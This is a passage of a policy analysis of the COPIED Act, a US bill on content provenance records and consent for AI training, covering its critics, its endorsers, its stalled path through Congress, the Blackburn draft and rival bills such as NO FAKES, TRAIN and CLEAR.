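Public Knowledge's best-known example is weaker. It warned that a reviewer who quotes from a book might break the law by using an AI spelling and grammar checker on her review. She would probably have a commercial purpose if a magazine was paying her, and the e-book might well carry a record. But the bill covers using the book "in order to" generate synthetic or synthetically-modified content, and the latter means content that algorithms have *significantly* modified. A reviewer who quotes a paragraph and accepts a few corrected commas hasn't used the book to generate either kind of content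 in any ordinary sense. It would be less clear if the checker rewrote half the review.

Public Knowledge gave a stronger example in the same sentence, a book review translated with AI. The software changes every word, including the quotation from the book, so a magazine that commissioned the translation could need the book owner's consent even though the quotation was fair use in the original language. A paid cartoonist who used an image generator to parody a marked news photograph could also need consent. Public Knowledge also listed research and educational works, but many of those have no commercial purpose and would fall outside the rule.

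### Work in the public domain

Public Knowledge complained that the bill's definition of "covered content" could include works in the public domain. ChatGPT Is Eating the World read the definition as limited to copyrighted content. The definition refers to any work of authorship "described in section 102" of the copyright statute. That section describes kinds of work, such as literary works and sound recordings, while other sections determine how long copyright lasts. A Dickens novel is still a literary work even though its copyright has expired, so Public Knowledge has the better reading.

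The bill's effect on developers who train on works that are out of copyright is unclear. Nobody owns the copyright in *Bleak House*, so nobody could set terms for it as "the owner of copyright". But the bill defines covered content as a "digital representation" of a work, so a library that had scanned the novel and attached a provenance record might claim to own the scan. It could then demand payment for training on a book that anyone may freely reprint. A court would probably reject that claim, and Congress could prevent it by limiting the definition to works still under copyright.

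### Consent before the courts decide

The courts are slow and AI training continues in the meantime, which gives creators a serious reply to the charge that the bill bypasses copyright law. Thomson Reuters sued ROSS in 2020, and the appeals court did not decide the case until September 2026. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 and still has no ruling on fair use. In endorsements that Senator Maria Cantwell's office collected in 2024, Mitch Glazier of the RIAA, the record labels' trade group, complained that technology companies were already profiting from unlicensed recordings while refusing to share basic facts about their training.

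Public Knowledge wanted Congress to leave the question to the courts and to a study by the Copyright Office. The office published that study in May 2025 and concluded that some training is fair use and some is not. It recommended letting the licensing market develop without government intervention for now, and it had reservations about requiring owners who object to training to opt out. The COPIED Act would require developers to ask permission, but only for work that somebody has marked, so in practice owners would still have to act first.

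That limit makes the rule easier to follow than a general duty to get consent. A developer could scan for records and skip the files that have them, and a record might identify whom to ask. Sag's objection about internet scale is therefore weaker against this bill, at least while few works carry records. It would become stronger if cameras and writing software attached them by default.

The delay in the courts is a good reason for Congress to decide whether training requires consent, and Congress is entitled to change copyright's balance. But the delay does not justify also restricting quotation, parody or translation. Glazier complained that companies were copying recordings to build products that compete with those recordings. Congress could address that by keeping the consent rule for training and adding a fair use exception to the separate ban on generating content, though developers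 would still object to the training rule.

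## Supporters, opponents and the bill's path through Congress

Few of the groups that endorsed the COPIED Act said much about its rule on AI training. In 2024, Senator Maria Cantwell's office published 15 statements of support in *Organizations in Support of Cantwell-led COPIED Act*. They came from performers, the music business, newspapers, broadcasters and Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group. Most of the statements were about deepfakes and transparency.

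### What the endorsers praised

SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, wanted its members to control the use of their faces and voices, and hoped that traceable records would help victims find whoever had misused their likenesses. The Nashville Songwriters Association International liked the idea of suing in a local civil court, which it thought songwriters could better afford. The bill lets owners sue in any "court of competent jurisdiction", which could include state courts, whereas copyright suits have to go to federal court.

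The RIAA, which complained at length about unlicensed training, praised the bill for giving "much needed visibility into AI development". That praise seems generous, because the bill would not make any developer disclose what it trained on, and NIST's standards on training data would be voluntary.

The newspaper groups mostly wrote about readers' trust in local news. The News/Media Alliance, which represents more than 2,200 publishers, said it wanted to "refine and advance" the bill but didn't say what it would change. Public Citizen argued that people have a right to know when they are looking at AI-generated content, and didn't mention AI training.

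The National Association of Broadcasters initially applauded the bill's ban on using broadcasters' news to train AI, or to create competing content, without consent and compensation. In the Senate Commerce Committee's April 2025 release, it applauded "efforts to prohibit" unlicensed training and no longer mentioned competing content. The bill's wording had not changed between the two statements, so the softer phrasing may be just an edit.

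The 2025 release carried 16 statements, most of them nearly identical to the earlier ones. The Seattle Times had dropped off the list, for no stated reason, and two groups had joined:

- The Television Academy said the bill would let its members control their "voice, likeness, and creative expressions". Only the last of these comes close to what the bill protects, and only for members who own their work.
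- NewsGuild-CWA, a journalists' union, attacked media companies that replace reporters with AI. The bill would not stop them. A publisher usually owns what its staff write, so it could consent to training on their articles and keep the fee.

The length of the list of supporters is better evidence of worry about deepfakes than of agreement on when developers should need consent. The groups that didn't mention the training rule in their press quotes may well support it, since a short quote can't cover a whole bill.

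### Opponents and the technology industry

Re:Create, a coalition whose members include technology companies, libraries and think tanks, openly opposes the bill. In *Advancing a Pro-Innovation, Pro-Creator, Pro-Consumer Copyright Agenda* (2025), a letter sent to the new Congress two months before the bill was reintroduced, it objected that the COPIED Act and similar bills would stop courts from applying fair use. It also warned that requiring a licence for all AI training would amount to a "massive tax" on research and leave the technology to a few dominant companies.

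Two think tanks raised economic concerns about the bill. The Foundation for American Innovation called its liability for AI training a giveaway to the largest AI companies, which can afford licences and lawyers. The American Action Forum's *COPIED Act of 2024* warned that developers might lose the data they need to improve their systems.

Re:Create's concern about small companies is reasonable, but the group was objecting to a broader rule than the one in this bill, which covers only marked work. But if publishers and photographers began marking nearly everything, large developers could buy licences to the newest work, while small ones might have to do without it.

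The Computer & Communications Industry Association and NetChoice, which both represent large internet companies, do not appear to have published a position on the COPIED Act. The trade group Chamber of Progress does not seem to have commented on it either, though its *TRAIN Act Could Derail AI Innovation* (2024) opposed a different bill, arguing that Congress should not regulate "what may prove perfectly legal conduct".

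Adobe has a stake in Content Credentials, but it does not appear to have said whether it wants the legal consequences that the COPIED Act would attach to such records. In *The CREATOR Act is the protection artists need in the age of AI* (2026), Adobe endorsed a separate bill aimed at deliberate commercial impersonation of identifiable artists. It also said creators need tools such as Content Credentials to show how they want AI developers to use their work.

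Public Knowledge objected to the COPIED Act on both substance and procedure, calling it "the wrong bill, at the wrong time, from the wrong policymakers." It argued that the House and Senate Judiciary Committees should handle copyright questions because their members have more experience with them.

The bill went to the Commerce Committee because it gives work to NIST and the FTC, which the committee oversees, and does not amend the copyright statute. Public Knowledge is right that the training rule would still do much of what copyright law does. A Judiciary subcommittee also held a hearing on AI training in July 2025, where the novelist David Baldacci described learning that an AI system could produce storylines that ripped off his own, as Giella recounts. Senators who regularly handle copyright might have asked sooner why the bill has no fair use exception.

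Public Knowledge also noted that the endorsers include trade associations for industries that are suing AI companies and inferred, less convincingly, that the endorsers doubted those lawsuits would succeed. A publisher that fully expects to win might still want a statute, because lawsuits take years and a ruling against one developer may not bind the next.

### Two referrals and no vote

Cantwell was well placed to advance the bill in 2024 because she chaired the committee that received it. On July 11, the day she introduced it, she told reporters she wanted a markup of some AI bills at the end of the month but would not name them, according to Axios (2024). A markup is the meeting at which a committee amends bills and votes on whether to send them to the full chamber. Public Knowledge soon heard that a hearing and markup on the COPIED Act might be only days or weeks away, but the law firm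 Mintz (2024) judged passage in that Congress unlikely.

The Senate Commerce Committee held the markup on July 31 and approved ten AI measures, by the count in DLA Piper's *Major AI legislation advances in Senate* (2024). They included the Take It Down Act, on intimate images published without consent, and a bill for a public education campaign about AI. The COPIED Act, S. 4674, is not among the results listed in the committee's *Executive Session* (2024).

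Lack of time does not fully explain the omission, because the committee approved a newer bill, S. 4769, on evaluating AI systems. Disagreement over the training rule might explain it, but Cantwell does not appear to have given a reason. A letter that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) sent her the day before does little to explain the omission. It backed the Take It Down Act and did not mention the COPIED Act, but the Chamber was writing about bills it expected the committee to take up.

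The committee never acted on S. 4674. A U.S. Senate timeline from mid-2026 for the second attempt, S. 1396, lists only its introduction and referral in April 2025.

In July 2025, after backing out of a compromise on limiting state AI laws, Blackburn told the Senate that it "has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology" and named the COPIED Act among the bills it had failed to pass. In the same speech, reported in IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*, she said the states had been the ones to act.

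### The Blackburn draft

In March 2026 Blackburn included the COPIED Act in a much larger package, a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. The name is an acronym of the bill's full title. According to Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape*, she said the president had asked her to "take a shot" at a starting point for a national AI law.

Title XIV of the draft is the COPIED Act with the year in its name updated. The summary published by Senator Marsha Blackburn's office covers the NIST standards, the marking tools, the ban on removing records, and enforcement by the FTC and the states. It omits the consent rule and private lawsuits, although both are in the draft. Section 1405(c) repeats the consent rule word for word apart from formatting, and section 1406(c) lets owners sue over the same violations and for the same remedies as S. 1396.

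One useful change is that the bans on stripping provenance records and on training without consent would start 180 days after enactment rather than at once. That is still a short time for a large platform to rebuild its upload system. Toolmakers would keep their two years.

Title XV would matter more to AI developers. It would amend the fair use section of the copyright statute so that unauthorised copying or processing of copyrighted works to train or develop AI is not fair use. This would cover noncommercial uses too, whether or not the work has a provenance record.

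If a company collected 1,000 of a newspaper's articles to train a chatbot, and the 500 older ones never carried provenance records, the newspaper would probably have no claim over those 500 under the consent rule alone. Title XV would remove the company's fair use defence for all 1,000, assuming they were still in copyright. A historian who trained a free search tool on the same archive would also lose that defence, although the consent rule would not have restricted her.

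Title XV also covers distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. The law would presume that the new model contains copyrighted material from the first. To rebut this, the developer would need "clear and convincing evidence" either that it had used only authorised material or that the new model does not contain, and cannot reproduce, protected expression from the first model's training data. A small company that distilled a model it had not built might find either very hard to prove.

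With Title XV in force, the consent rule would matter much less. It might still help owners who had not registered their works, because they would generally have to register before filing a copyright suit.

Several endorsers of the COPIED Act also backed the draft, but they emphasised different things. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* (2026), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, lists the RIAA, the News/Media Alliance, the Nashville songwriters and the National Music Publishers' Association among the supporters. The music publishers, who had praised the COPIED Act for labelling AI content, now praised Blackburn for protecting songwriters from "fake fair use arguments". The RIAA wrote that courts had made clear that training requires a licence, although the courts had not done so. None of the published statements mentions provenance records or watermarks.

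Blackburn had not introduced the draft when Roll Call wrote about it, and the Congressional Research Service still called it a discussion draft in mid-November. Its size may hurt its chances, because several committees could claim jurisdiction over parts of it.

### The White House and the Justice Department

Blackburn presented the draft as a way to carry out President Trump's AI agenda, but Title XV conflicts with what the White House asked for. In its legislative framework, also published in March 2026, the administration said it believed that training on copyrighted material is lawful. It acknowledged that others disagree, wanted the courts to decide, and asked Congress to take no action "that would impact the judiciary's resolution" of the question (quoted in Giella).

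Title XV would settle the question outright. The COPIED Act's consent rule conflicts less directly with the administration's position, because it would create a separate duty and leave fair use law unchanged. A supporter could argue that the courts would remain free to rule on fair use. But a ruling in the developers' favour would have little practical value for marked work, because they would still need consent, so the administration would probably object to the consent rule as well.

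The administration has since sided with OpenAI in court. In a September 2026 brief, the Justice Department claimed a "strong interest" in the rejection of any argument that training language models on copyrighted texts breaks copyright law. That position is compatible with leaving the decision to judges, but it makes the president seem less likely to sign a bill that requires consent.

The framework suggests that Congress consider letting creators negotiate collectively with AI companies for payment without risking antitrust liability. It also supports protection against unauthorised copies of a person's voice or likeness. Provenance records could help with collective licensing by showing whom to pay, even if training without consent remained legal.

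### Rival bills

The NO FAKES Act, S. 4591, a bill on voices and likenesses, has made more progress than the COPIED Act. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it on June 18, 2026 and sent it to the full Senate, according to Ripon Advance's *Senate Judiciary Committee passes Blackburn’s bipartisan NO FAKES Act* (2026). Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, sponsors the bill, and Blackburn is a cosponsor.

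The NO FAKES Act would make people and companies liable for distributing an unauthorised digital replica of someone's voice or appearance, and platforms liable for hosting one if they knew the person had not agreed. This is much closer to what SAG-AFTRA and the Television Academy asked for, because an actor could sue over a fake without owning any footage. The bill also has First Amendment exclusions, an exemption for libraries, archives and research institutions, and a procedure for contesting removals. The COPIED Act's training rule has no similar provisions.

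Two other bills would make developers disclose what they trained on. The TRAIN Act would let a copyright owner get a subpoena from a court clerk by swearing to a good-faith belief that a developer had used her work. If the developer ignored the subpoena, a court would presume that it had copied the work unless the developer proved otherwise. Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, introduced the bill with Blackburn and two other senators in 2025, and a House version followed in January 2026.

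Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and John Curtis, a Utah Republican, introduced the CLEAR Act in February 2026. It would require developers to send the Copyright Office a detailed summary of the registered works in their training data 30 days before a commercial release, according to IPWatchdog's *CLEAR Act Would Establish Notice Requirements for Copyrighted Works in AI Training*. A copyright owner could sue a developer that failed to file this notice, with penalties of $5,000 per failure, up to $2.5 million. The penalties would go to the Copyright Office, but an owner who won would recover legal costs.

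| Bill | Main rule | Must developers get consent to train? | Furthest step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPIED Act | Protects provenance records and marked work | Yes, for commercial use of marked work | Referral to committee |
| NO FAKES Act | Bars unauthorised replicas of a voice or likeness | No | Committee approval |
| TRAIN Act | Lets owners subpoena training records | No | Introduction in both chambers |
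| CLEAR Act | Requires notice of registered works used in training | No | Introduction in the Senate |

The two disclosure bills would fill a gap in the COPIED Act. A photographer can do little with a right to refuse training if she can't find out that a developer used her pictures. She might find out through a TRAIN Act subpoena, and the COPIED Act would then give her a claim that does not depend on fair use. Blackburn's draft would combine these two bills by including the TRAIN Act as Title XIII. It also includes the NO FAKES Act as Title XII.

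### The next Congress

As of December 2026, S. 1396 has about a month left before it expires with the current Congress. Senators could still attach its text to a larger bill, but after 20 months without a committee vote that looks very unlikely.

Cantwell and Heinrich both won new terms in 2024 and could introduce the bill a third time. They would need a new Republican partner, because Blackburn is leaving to become governor. Possible partners include Curtis and Josh Hawley of Missouri, a cosponsor of the TRAIN Act, although neither has backed the COPIED Act. A supportive committee chair would help, but the bill missed the markup in 2024 even though Cantwell chaired the committee.

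The standards provisions would be easier to pass than the training rule. The Foundation for American Innovation thinks NIST's involvement could be useful, and even Public Knowledge conceded that some provisions fit with earlier White House and Senate plans. A bill limited to standards would avoid the dispute over fair use, but it would drop the training rule, which the broadcasters singled out for praise. Judging by their 2026 statements, the music publishers and the RIAA also seem to care most about training now.

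The pending fair use decision in the OpenAI case could change what each side wants from Congress. If OpenAI wins, creators' groups will have more reason to seek a consent rule, and developers will have a favorable ruling to protect. If OpenAI loses, developers may seek a law themselves, perhaps one that sets up collective licensing at a predictable price.
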